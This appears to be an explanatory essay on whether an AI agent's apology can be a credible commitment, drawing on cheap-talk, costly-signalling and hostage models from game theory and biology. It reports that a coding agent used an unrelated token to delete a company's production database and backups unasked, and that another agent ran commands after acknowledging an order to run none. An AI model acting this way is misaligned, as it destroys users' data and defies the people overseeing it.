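# When an apology from an AI agent can be a credible commitment

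## What does an apology do, and what is different when an AI makes it?

An apology is a statement acknowledging harm to the person who suffered it, usually made by whoever caused the harm to repair the relationship. The person harmed then has to decide whether to keep dealing with the speaker. AI agents now produce apologies too. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) chooses actions and carries them out through software, such as editing files, sending messages or running commands. When an agent does damage, its user can ask for an explanation and get a fluent, contrite paragraph within seconds. Whether that paragraph gives the user any reason to expect the agent to behave better is a question of credibility, which economists and game theorists have studied for decades in promises, threats and ordinary talk.

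### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post on X by the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it hit a mismatch in the login credentials. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and the backups that Crane knew of, and the agent deleted all of it in nine seconds.

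Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The agent began its reply by quoting, in capitals, an instruction never to guess. It then said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, had checked nothing, and had run a destructive command that nobody requested. Crane called the message a confession. Farrant (2026), in the Euronews report *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, called it an apology, although the text Crane published does not contain the word "sorry".

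Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the command and the token, but Crane is the only source for the wording of the agent's message. Railway recovered the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive reaching Crane, according to the ABC News report by Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had always had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Railway then extended the 48 hours to deletions sent by programs because of the incident, according to its release note of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays the deletion of backups.

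These changes make the next such deletion easier to reverse, whether an apologetic agent or a faulty script causes it, but they did not change the agent. Railway could have made all of them even if the agent had written nothing.

### The parts of an apology

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on apologies by machines, breaks an apology into twelve components and illustrates them with Taylor, a café server who looks at a phone and spills coffee over a customer's book. Five of the twelve components matter most here.

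| Part | The café server | The agent's message to Crane |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the wrong | Admits damaging the book and disturbing the customer | Says it deleted a database volume, an irreversible act |
| Taking responsibility | "I was being incredibly careless" | "I decided to do it on my own" |
| Expressing regret | Feels awful about it | Harsh self-criticism, but no statement of sorrow |
| Promising reform | Will keep the phone away | None |
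| Offering repair | Offers to replace the book | None |

In its message, the agent describes thoroughly what it did but makes no commitment about its future behavior. It comes closest when it says it should have asked first or found a safer solution. This is a judgment of its past actions, though a reader could easily take it as a promise. The lack of a promise is not very significant, since Crane had asked only for an explanation. If he had asked for a promise, the model would very probably have written one, and he would have learned little more from it.

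The message does well at taking responsibility, but even that part deserves some suspicion, because an abject confession can be wrong about who did what. The agent heaped the blame on itself. Crane, who had every reason to be angry with it, blamed Cursor's safeguards and Railway's design more than he blamed the agent. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's token-issuing process had steered the customer towards a token with more power than the job needed. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks how anyone could expect a chatbot that has just contributed to a serious mistake to apportion the fault accurately.

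Harland and colleagues also list demonstration, a component that no wording can supply. Taylor demonstrates the apology by actually replacing the book and putting the phone away. In a game with several rounds, the equivalent is *follow-through*, which means that the apologising party cooperates in the rounds after its apology. Crane's post reports a small example of missing follow-through from December 2025, when a Cursor user typed an order to run nothing and the agent acknowledged the order, then immediately ran more commands.

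### What a listener can learn

Someone who hears an apology may want to know whether the harm was an accident, what kind of partner they are dealing with, and what that partner will do next. An apology can answer one of these questions and leave the others open.

Taylor's spill was plainly an accident, but a server who reads messages while carrying hot coffee will have more accidents, so "I didn't mean to" can be true and still count against the speaker. Crane's agent made the same plea when it said that it had guessed. If that is accurate, the system guesses before running irreversible commands, which should reassure nobody. Good character doesn't settle what a partner will do next either. A well-meaning partner may face the same temptation or the same confusing credentials tomorrow, and a partner of bad character may behave well if someone has removed the opportunity to misbehave.

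Game theorists describe character in terms of types. A *reliable type* will mostly cooperate in future and an *unreliable type* mostly will not, but the listener cannot see which type the speaker is. An apology is informative about the speaker's type if reliable and unreliable speakers would behave differently when an apology is due.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and commitments

*When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018), a mathematical study of how guilt could have evolved, gives an example that works for all three terms. Someone has stolen a cupcake and is deciding whether to apologise to the person who baked it.

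Suppose first that the thief says "Sorry, it won't happen again." This is *cheap talk*, a message that the sender gives up nothing to send, that binds no one and that cannot be checked when it is sent. The definition follows Farrell (1987), who showed in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* that such messages can still help firms to coordinate when they decide whether to enter a market. A thief who has reformed and a thief who plans to be back tomorrow both want forgiveness, so both will say sorry, and the apology doesn't help the listener tell them apart. Theorists call this a *pooling equilibrium*, where an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that such messages are never credible and the view that they generally bring about good outcomes. Talk can inform when the interests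 of speaker and listener overlap enough, but it fails, as Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4*, in games where the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth.

Now suppose the baker will accept an apology only if it comes with a fresh batch of cupcakes. In invented numbers, the batch costs the thief 5. For a thief who means to stop stealing, being welcome in the kitchen for the next year is worth 20. For one who will steal again tomorrow, forgiveness is worth a single cupcake, say 1, and then he would need to bring another batch to be forgiven again. So only the thief who means to stop brings the cupcakes. The batch is a *costly signal*, an act that is informative because it is worthwhile for one kind of sender and not for another. Because the two types behave differently, this is a *separating equilibrium*. The batch is also *compensation*, a transfer from the one who apologises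 to the one who was harmed. The signal depends on the size of the cost, since both types would bring a batch that cost 0.50 and neither would bring one that cost 25.

In the third version, the thief hands over their key to the kitchen, or leaves 50 with a colleague who will give it to the baker if the thief steals again. This is a *commitment*, an arrangement that makes breaking one's word impossible (the key) or worse than keeping it (the deposit). A costly signal gives the baker evidence about the thief, who remains as free to steal as before. A commitment directly prevents or discourages the next theft, so a baker who holds the key does not need to know whether the thief has reformed.

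### One mistake between two players who copy each other

Measuring the value of an apology requires a setting where players lose something when cooperation breaks down. This is usually the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Rosenstock and O'Connor use the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

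| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same holds for B. In a single round, both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

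Repetition changes this, because a player can respond to a defection in a later round. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, each round leads to another with probability *n*, so a game lasts 1/(1 − *n*) rounds on average, or 20 rounds when *n* = 0.95. One simple strategy, tit for tat, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's previous move. Two players who both follow it cooperate in every round, as long as neither makes a mistake.

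Real players sometimes make mistakes. *Noise* is the chance that a player who meant to cooperate defects by mistake, or is seen as having defected. Suppose A makes one such mistake in round 2.

| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates, copying B | Defects, copying A | 0 | 3 |
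| 4 | Defects, copying B | Cooperates, copying A | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates, copying B | Defects, copying A | 0 | 3 |

From here the players take turns punishing each other for the previous punishment. After 20 rounds A has 32 and B has 29, instead of 40 each. Only another mistake can break the pattern, and it could make things worse. If A slips again in round 3, both defect, and they keep copying each other's defection for 1 point each per round. If mistakes keep happening at any rate below one half, the pair eventually spends equal time in all four cells of the payoff table. By the formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, their long-run average is (2 + 1 + 0 + 3)/4, or 1.5 a round, compared with 2 without mistakes. Rosenstock and O'Connor describe the same trap with two hunters who share meat, where one keeps a kill because he is unusually hungry and each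 then refuses the other in turn.

An apology after round 2 could end all this at once. If A says the defection was a mistake, and B believes it and cooperates in round 3, both go back to earning 2. But A may be a *faker*, a player who apologises after defecting and then defects again. If B forgives a faker, the faker earns another 3 in round 3, and B gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned by defecting. B wants to forgive mistakes and refuse fakers, but the apology may be worded the same way in both cases.

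### What sets a language model apart

The models above assume that the same party does the harm, makes the apology, remembers it and lives with the consequences. This is mostly true of people, but each part of the assumption can be false for a language model.

An AI model gives up almost nothing by writing the text of an apology, and it can write its hundredth as easily as its first. A person who apologises usually suffers at least some embarrassment and makes an admission that others may later hold against them. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) gives an example from October 2024, in which a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that a wrong answer a few days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, but it also asked what the topic had been, so it was apologising for an answer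 it could not identify.

An AI agent may also keep no memory of its apology. Some systems carry information from one conversation to the next, but others start afresh each time and have no record of the apology when they could next honour it. A single model can run in many copies that serve different people at once, and the copy that apologises may have no connection with the copy that acts next.

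PocketOS and its customers bore the loss from the deletion, and Railway did the repair. The agent lost nothing. An agent's *operator*, the company or person who deploys it and can change, restrict or replace it, does have money and a reputation at stake, but the operator is usually not the one apologizing. (In the April case, PocketOS was both operator and victim.) The cupcake argument depends on who pays. A price deters an insincere thief because the same thief pays it and would gain from the next theft. With an AI agent, somebody has to arrange for the party that pays to be the party that would gain.

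### Credibility without remorse

Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots cannot apologise in the full sense, because an apology takes beliefs, intentions and a first-person attitude towards one's own wrong, and chatbots have none of these. They add that if a chatbot did perform better after apologising, the improvement would not show that the apology had expressed a change of heart. Even if they are right, a listener deciding whether to cooperate in the next round can still ask whether the improvement was to be expected. Magnus and colleagues also allow that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors.

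Evolutionary work on apology explicitly separates the behaviour from the feeling. Rosenstock and O'Connor's "guilt-prone" player follows a rule: it apologises after a mistaken defection, accepts apologies from others and returns to cooperating. Nothing in the mathematics represents a feeling. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) also sets inner sincerity aside when studying language models. It compares the reason a model gives for apologising with the move it makes afterwards. If a model gives "trust repair" as its reason and then defects, that counts as a mismatch between language and behaviour.

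Remorse still matters among people, partly as evidence. Rosenstock and O'Connor cite research linking guilt in humans to making amends and breaking fewer norms, so a listener who detects real guilt has learned something about what the other person will do. That inference is only as reliable as the link between guilt and conduct. A language model produces the vocabulary of guilt because its training text is full of it. Until someone has measured how often better conduct follows those words in a given system, they are weak evidence about its next action, even if the system does feel something.

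## Can an apology that costs nothing carry information?

Researchers can use theory to identify what would make an apology good evidence before anyone measures how a given system behaves after apologising. In *Apologies as Signals* (2012), the economist Benjamin Ho built a general model that treats an apology as a choice the sender makes with the listener's opinion in mind. In his base model, an apology that costs nothing carries no information. This result assumes that every sender wants the same response and that a false apology costs no more than a true one. If either assumption fails, a free apology can carry information.

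### The model, step by step

Suppose a sender, such as an employee, a firm or an AI agent, does a job for a listener, who can end the relationship. Chance determines beforehand whether the sender is reliable, and only the sender knows the result. In this invented example, the listener starts out 80% sure that the sender is reliable.

The outcome of the job depends partly on the sender's type and partly on luck. Say that a reliable sender fails in 1 job out of 10 and an unreliable one in 4 out of 10. The job fails. The listener sees the failure but not its cause, and revises its belief by Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by how likely it made the thing that happened:

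(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.5

After one failure, the listener has gone from fairly confident to undecided. Psychologists study the same problem under the name "attribution", which is how people judge how much of an act to explain by someone's character and how much by the situation. Ho links his theory to that work.

The sender now chooses whether to apologise, and apologising may cost it something. After hearing an apology or silence, the listener again revises its belief that the sender is reliable, then decides whether to stay or leave. If another job is worth 4 to the listener when the sender is reliable and −6 when it is unreliable, and leaving is worth 0, the listener should stay only if its belief is above 0.6. At 0.5 it would leave, so the sender keeps the relationship only if the apology raises that belief above 0.6.

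How far the belief moves depends on how often each type apologises after a failure. If *p* is the belief before the apology, the belief afterwards is

*p* × (reliable rate) / [*p* × (reliable rate) + (1 − *p*) × (unreliable rate)]

| Reliable senders apologise | Unreliable senders apologise | Belief after an apology | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 30% of the time | 0.75 | 0.125 |
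| 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If reliable senders apologize at a rate of 0.9 and unreliable senders at 0.3, an apology raises the listener's probability that the sender is reliable from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75, and the listener stays. If both apologize at a rate of 0.9, the probability remains 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45), or 0.5. A moving apology is better evidence than a clumsy one only if reliable senders are more likely than unreliable ones to make moving apologies.

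The last column matters as much as the one before it, because an apology can raise the listener's belief only if its absence would have lowered it. In the first row, senders apologise after 60% of failures, so the listener's average belief afterwards is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the same as before. This average never changes, whatever the numbers in the row. If senders of every type apologise after every failure, the listener learns nothing about a sender's type from an apology.

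### Why a free apology reveals nothing in the base model

A sender apologises when the gain from the listener's better opinion exceeds the cost. If the relationship is worth *V* to the sender and the apology costs *c*, the condition is

*V* × (chance the listener stays after an apology − chance it stays after silence) > *c*

Ho's Proposition 5 covers the case where an apology is free (*c* = 0). In any stable outcome, such an apology leaves the listener believing what it believed before. If a free apology improved the listener's opinion, both types of sender would apologise after every failure, because both would rather keep the relationship than lose it. Since both types would apologise equally often, by Bayes' rule the apology could not improve the listener's opinion. If apologising made the listener think worse of the sender, neither type would apologise, and the listener would have no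 apologies to learn from.

People may keep apologising even when an apology requires no sacrifice. If listeners hold silence against a sender, everyone has to apologise, so the apology carries no information. However, people do not treat such apologies as empty, since the words "I am sorry" did affect behaviour in Ho's laboratory game.

An apology that costs something to make can distinguish reliable senders from unreliable ones. Suppose the relationship is worth 10 to a reliable sender but only 3 to an unreliable one, which expects to be found out soon. If the listener stays after an apology and leaves after silence, only the reliable sender will apologise at any cost between 3 and 10. At a cost of 0, both will apologise, so the listener can't tell them apart even though they value the relationship differently.

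The condition for apologising also explains why Ho predicts more frequent apologies in long relationships, between well-matched partners, and early in a relationship. A long future raises *V*, and so does a good match, because a replacement would be worse. Early on, the listener has seen little, so an apology can change its belief a lot. Apology rates of 0.9 and 0.3 raise a belief of 0.5 to 0.75, but raise a belief of 0.98 only to about 0.993. A chatbot that apologises as readily to a stranger as to a customer of two years shows no sign of weighing these factors.

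### Three routes to an informative apology

Ho's model allows reliable and unreliable senders to apologise at different rates for three reasons.

An apology may hurt the reliable type less than the unreliable type. If an employer files every admission of fault and dismisses anyone with three on file, an admission does little harm to someone who expects to make one mistake a year and a great deal to someone who expects to make one a week. This is true even though both use the same words and may value the relationship equally.

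The relationship may be worth more to the reliable type, as in the example with 10 and 3, but this difference can make an apology informative only if apologizing has a cost for both types. A language model's apology is nearly free to produce, so it does not meet that requirement unless somebody attaches a cost to it.

Reliable and unreliable senders may also fail in different circumstances. Suppose that an apology triggers an internal inquiry whose findings the listener never sees. The inquiry reduces the sender's payoff by 2 if an outage caused the failure and by 12 if it did not. The relationship is worth 10 to either type, so both apologise after an outage and stay silent otherwise. If outages cause 90% of a reliable sender's failures and 30% of an unreliable sender's, an apology raises the listener's probability that the sender is reliable from 0.5 to 0.75. Both types are equally honest,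 but the apology is informative because senders apologise only after outages, which account for more of the reliable sender's failures.

### Why the best price lies in the middle

A cost can make an apology informative, but in Ho's model welfare is highest when that cost is intermediate. The example with 10 and 3 shows why, assuming the money is simply lost and the listener is at 0.5 after a failure. The last two columns give gains relative to parting.

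| Cost of apologising | Who apologises | Listener's response to an apology | Reliable sender's net gain | Listener's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both types or neither | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | All reliable senders and two-thirds of unreliable ones | Stays half the time | 3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Reliable senders only | Stays | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | Reliable senders only | Stays | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | Nobody | None to respond to | 0 | 0 |

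In the row for 1.5, two-thirds of unreliable senders apologise. If all of them did, the listener's belief would stay at 0.5 and the listener would leave, so they would have no reason to apologise. If none did, the listener would always stay after an apology, and an unreliable sender could gain 3 by giving up 1.5. When two-thirds apologise, an apology raises the listener's belief to exactly 0.6, where the listener is indifferent between staying and leaving. The listener stays half the time, so an unreliable sender gives up 1.5 for a half chance of 3 and gains nothing on average. The reliable sender loses half its relationships because of the imitators.

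Once the cost passes 3, unreliable senders stop apologising. Any further increase is wasted, and above 10 reliable senders stop too. The best cost is therefore just above the most an unreliable sender would accept. Compensation such as the cupcakes avoids the waste, but reliable senders will still stop apologising if it costs them more than the relationship is worth.

The same pattern appears in a model of conflict between two groups in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026). A normal group prefers peace if it expects peace, and a bad group always attacks. In each period, an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other. The older one remembers, possibly mistakenly, whether the other side attacked last time, and can pay to send a private reassurance before they both act. When the cost is in a middle range, normal senders sometimes pay it, but only if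 they remember an attack. Bad senders imitate them just often enough to keep the listener indifferent, as in the row for 1.5. If the message costs too little, imitation makes it uninformative, and if it costs too much, nobody sends it.

This reassurance comes from the side that believes it was attacked, so it is not quite an apology. It makes conflict between two normal groups begin less often, but a conflict that does begin lasts as long as it would have without the messages. The result most relevant to free apologies comes from an extension of the model. Free talk is uninformative in the baseline, but Gyarmathy and Lukyanov show that an arbitrarily small cost difference of the right kind between the types makes it partly informative.

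### When speaker and listener want the same thing

Proposition 5 assumes that an unreliable sender wants the listener to think it reliable, but speakers often have no such wish to mislead. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer that has to give her either a demanding or an undemanding job. Able Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other, which bores her. Less able Sally gets 0 from the demanding job, which wears her out, and 1 from the other. She can tell the employer which she is, at no cost, and the employer can believe her. If less able Sally instead got 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it paid better and nobody monitored the work closely, she would claim high ability too, and the employer would learn nothing from the claim.

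Farrell and Rabin call a message *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. An apology can contain some messages that are self-signalling and some that aren't. "I'm normally very careful" is not self-signalling, because careless senders would like to be believed too. "Sorry, the totals in the third column are wrong" is self-signalling if the sender also wants the report to come out right. An agent's apology can therefore help the listener find what needs repairing, even if the agent gives up nothing by making it, but it may be a poor guide to whether to keep using the agent.

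When a speaker's and listener's interests partly conflict, talk alone can convey rough information. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this in 1982, and the same reasoning applies to an agent admitting how much of a failure was its own fault. Suppose the agent's share of the fault is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener sets the level of supervision equal to its estimate of that share, while the agent wants a level 0.1 below its true share. An exact confession isn't credible, because an agent with a share of 0.6 would say 0.5, the listener would learn to add 0.1, and the agent would then report an even lower number.

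Suppose instead that the agent can say only "mostly not my fault" or "mostly my fault", and that the listener takes these to mean a share below 0.7 and a share above 0.7. The listener then sets supervision at the average of the range, which is 0.35 or 0.85. An agent whose true share is 0.75 would like supervision of 0.65. That is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so the agent admits that the failure was mostly its fault, because denying it would bring far less supervision than it wants. The wider the gap between what the two sides want, the less such talk can convey. In this example, it conveys nothing once the agent wants 0.25 less supervision than it deserves.

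This reasoning depends on the listener paying attention. Every game of free talk also has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the listener ignores whatever it hears and the speaker, knowing this, says anything. Farrell and Rabin consider this equilibrium absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to lie. In their account, people start with the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. This is also a sensible way to treat a machine's apology, provided the listener can work out what the system, or the company that trained it, gains from being believed.

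In one variant of Ho's model, an apology is also a promise. Promises raise a further problem, because the speaker has yet to act. Farrell and Rabin call a message *self-committing* if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I'm going to the Italian restaurant" is self-committing between friends who want to eat together. "I'll cooperate next time" is neither self-committing nor self-signalling in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because being believed only makes defection more profitable.

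Repetition can make the promise self-committing, since breaking it may end cooperation for good. The promise still isn't self-signalling, because a faker also wants one more round of trust. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a forgiven faker gets 3 in a round where mutual defection would have given it 1. If the listener then goes back to defecting for ever, the faker still ends up 2 better off than if it had never been forgiven. Farrell and Rabin remark that such an offer would become self-signalling if the punishment left the cheat sufficiently worse off than if cooperation had never started. Here, the punishment would have to take away more than 2. Because a player can always get at least 1 a round by defecting, that loss has to come from outside the game, for example through a fine or losing other partners.

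*Cheap talk when interests conflict* (Silk, Kaldor and Boyd, 2000) presents a model in which low-cost signals evolve between animals with conflicting interests and nothing to coordinate, as long as the animals meet repeatedly. Lying is risky in a long relationship because others can stop heeding the liar's signals.

### Honest senders need not pay

The example of the peacock did much to popularize the idea that a signal must burden its sender to be believed. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed what became the *handicap principle*, which holds that an extravagant tail is a reliable sign of quality because a weak bird could not carry the burden. Alan Grafen's 1990 mathematical model seemed to confirm it. If the principle applied to apologies, a sincere sender would always have to suffer a little.

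A signal can carry information even when it costs an honest sender nothing, as Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed with a very small model in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*. Animals in the model differ in quality, and each can advertise any quality up to its own for free but dies if it advertises more. Every animal then advertises its true quality, at no cost. The penalty for exaggerating keeps the signals honest, even though no animal ever incurs it. The penalty doesn't have to be so drastic. Lachmann and colleagues also prove that honest signals can be almost free when the cost rises smoothly with the advertised quality, as long as it rises steeply enough just beyond the true quality.

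Their example from nature is the black bib of the male sparrow, which indicates fighting ability and takes almost no resources to grow. Other sparrows can test a bib by picking a fight, and they attack birds that fight worse than their bibs indicate. A peahen can't test a peacock this way because the quality of his genes shows up only in his offspring, after she has chosen a mate.

An honest signal can be free only if the cost of signalling depends on whether the signal is true. Predators may hear a begging chick whether it is starving or merely greedy, and Lachmann and colleagues accept that honest begging will be costly when the risk is the same for both. An apology that costs reliable and unreliable senders the same amount has the same problem, which is why the reliable sender had to bear a cost of more than 3.

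Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, go further and argue that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. They argue that Grafen misinterpreted his own model, in which males are honest because exaggerating would harm a low-quality male more than it would benefit him, not because of how much honest males spend on signalling. They add that decades of fieldwork, including studies of the peacock's train, have produced no unambiguous evidence for the principle. That assessment of the fieldwork comes from committed critics, but the theoretical point does not depend on it. The model in which exaggeration is fatal is enough to establish that point.

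Researchers also disagree about whether to call signals kept honest by punishment "costly signals". Two overviews of the field had declined to, partly because the honest signaller may lose nothing. Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, argues that they do count. Fraser is right if a costly signal is an act that benefits one kind of sender and not another, and a reliable sender can then send one without losing anything. The overviews also objected that somebody needs a reason to do the punishing. Fraser does not think this disqualifies such signals, but it is a real problem for anyone relying on them. If a user finds it too much trouble to check an agent's apologies, the agent can again make false ones without being punished.

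### Excuses that can be checked

A free apology can carry information if it includes an excuse that the listener can check and punish when false, as with the sparrow's bib. In the earlier example, the relationship is worth 10 to a reliable sender and 3 to an unreliable one. The apology blames an outage, and the excuse is true only if the sender is reliable. The listener checks some excuses against the records and imposes a penalty of 8 on any it judges false. If it catches half of the false excuses, the average penalty for a false one is 4, more than the 3 the unreliable sender could gain. If it also wrongly condemns one true excuse in twenty, a reliable sender loses 0.4 on average, which is its only loss from apologising. Reliable senders therefore keep apologising, and unreliable ones stop.

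Lachmann and colleagues point out the same weakness in penalties that other animals impose. The signaller is punished for what the receiver thinks it signalled, so sparrows that misread each other's bibs would fight even if every bib were honest. Better records reduce this harm. Poor records increase it, because if the listener caught only one false excuse in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 30, and every wrongly condemned sender would receive it too.

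Checking does not have to be perfect, and a false excuse can be hard to produce without being costly. Biologists traditionally separate signals that physical constraints make impossible to fake, called indices, from signals that anyone can fake and only cost keeps honest. Huttegger, Bruner and Zollman (2015), in *The Handicap Principle Is an Artifact*, argue that this sharp division comes from how theorists have built their models. When they drop the division, cost becomes one of several things that prevent deception, and "probably not the most important".

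An apology can carry information without any payment if it comes with evidence that unreliable senders have difficulty faking. Suppose a reliable sender can always support its excuse with a log, and a fraction f of unreliable senders can forge a convincing one. A listener who initially gives the sender a 0.5 probability of being reliable should put that probability at 1 / (1 + f) after seeing the log. That is 1 if nobody can forge a log, 0.75 if a third of unreliable senders can, and 0.5 if all of them can. For an AI agent, f depends heavily on who writes the log. The agent can't easily alter a record kept by the cloud provider, but a summary it writes afterwards is as easy to fake as the apology itself.

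An apology that is free for an honest sender can be informative if a false one is expensive or difficult. It is then no longer cheap talk in the strict sense, because the listener can check it or make the sender answer for it. The condition applies separately to each claim in the apology. Railway's engineer could confirm which command the PocketOS agent had run and which token it had used, but that did not establish that the agent had "guessed". Lachmann and colleagues predict free signals where interests coincide or where the receiver can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere. The listener can often verify a statement about what caused a failure. The listener cannot verify "It won't happen again" when the sender says it, because the only proof comes in later rounds, after the listener has decided whether to stay.

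## What turns an apology into a commitment?

A promise is easier to believe if the speaker would lose something by breaking it. The possible loss makes the promise a commitment, which changes the speaker's incentives, whereas a signal only reveals what the speaker is already like.

A single act can both discourage someone from breaking a commitment and give evidence of their plans. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, describes an employer who is about to spend heavily on training a new professional, who could then leave for a better offer. The employee might sign a contract to repay part of the cost if they leave early. This makes leaving more expensive for anyone who signs, and it compensates the employer. Or the employee might buy a house near the office. That also makes leaving more expensive, and it is evidence about the employee's plans, because someone who expected an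 offer from a distant city would be reluctant to buy. But the employer gets nothing from the house if the employee leaves anyway.

Evidence about plans can go out of date. An employee who expected no job offers may receive one next year, but the repayment clause will still apply.

### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained how people can gain by giving up some of their freedom of choice. In his example, a seller knows that a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, so he has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes the claim true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he would walk away.

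The bet makes it more expensive for the buyer to go back on his word. Other devices remove the option, such as the time lock on a bank vault, which makes threatening the staff pointless. Both kinds of device work only if the other side knows about them. If the buyer keeps his bet secret, he restricts himself without influencing the seller.

Schelling treats promises as a separate problem, because the person who receives a promise can release the speaker from it. He points out that a corporation's "right" to be sued is really a power to make promises, since nobody would lend to a company that couldn't be sued. Some people want this power but lack it. For example, a kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to free his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to go to the police, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner commit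 a shameful act in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him into silence.

Someone who apologises may be willing to accept a penalty for breaking their promise but have nothing to forfeit. Schelling mentions a contractor with no assets to pay damages if he loses a lawsuit. A software agent that owns nothing has the same problem unless somebody else puts up the money.

### Hostages

Economists use the word *hostage* for something of value that a person pledges in this way. The term owes much to *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983), which distinguishes commitments that support exchange from threats made in conflict and rivalry. A hostage that backs an apology supports exchange, because both sides want the relationship to continue.

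Raub works out how large the hostage has to be. The sender pledges it, the listener decides whether to trust the sender, and the sender then honours or abuses that trust. The sender loses the hostage only by abusing trust. If nothing else can go wrong, the sender does better by honouring trust when the hostage is worth more to them than the gain from abuse. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a forgiven player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so any hostage worth more than 1 makes cooperation the better choice in that round.

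This assumes a sender who weighs the loss before acting. A careless sender may know that it is careless and still be unable to stop. To keep such a sender out, the hostage must be large enough that the sender would rather not pledge. The sender gets 1 from mutual defection if it doesn't pledge, and 3 minus the hostage if it pledges and then defects, so the hostage must be worth more than 2. A hostage worth 1.5 would restrain a calculating cheat but would not keep out a careless sender.

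A hostage can also be too large. Raub's fuller model allows for a sender honouring trust but losing the hostage through bad luck. If being trusted is worth 1 to a reliable sender and it loses the hostage this way 5% of the time, it will refuse to pledge anything worth more than about 20.

It also matters who receives a forfeited hostage. *The Language of Law and Economics* (Parisi, 2017) retells Williamson's story of a besieged king who must surrender one of his two daughters and chooses the uglier one, so his enemies will be less tempted to keep her. The best hostage is valuable to the giver but nearly worthless to the taker. A user who collected $100 whenever an apologetic agent failed again would have a reason to find failures. Yet Raub reports that in experiments, hostages that compensate the other party have a strong effect on trust and cooperation. Giving the $100 to a charity would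 remove the user's temptation but leave them with nothing after a real failure.

### Guilt as a guarantee

The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that moral emotions can secure a promise as a hostage would. Suppose cheating a partner would make someone feel guilt as bad as losing 1.5. Defecting against a partner who cooperates is then worth 1.5 instead of 3, while cooperating is still worth 2. The person keeps the promise even when nobody is watching, because they cannot switch off the guilt. Jack Hirshleifer made a similar argument in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). A purely calculating person would abandon a costly threat or promise when the time came to carry it out, but an angry or grateful person may carry it out anyway.

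Guilt that nobody can detect still restrains the person who feels it, but it gives a listener no reason to trust them. Frank therefore also needs to claim that guilt is hard to fake. If people could see who was truly sorry, they could forgive only those people, and an apology would not have to involve any sacrifice.

O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, argues that guilt does not seem to have evolved to be seen. Anger and fear have typical facial expressions and postures, but guilt has none, so nobody can pick out a guilty person by looking. O'Connor gives more weight to what guilt makes people do. They accept punishment, punish themselves and pay for the damage, and these burdens deter people from faking guilt.

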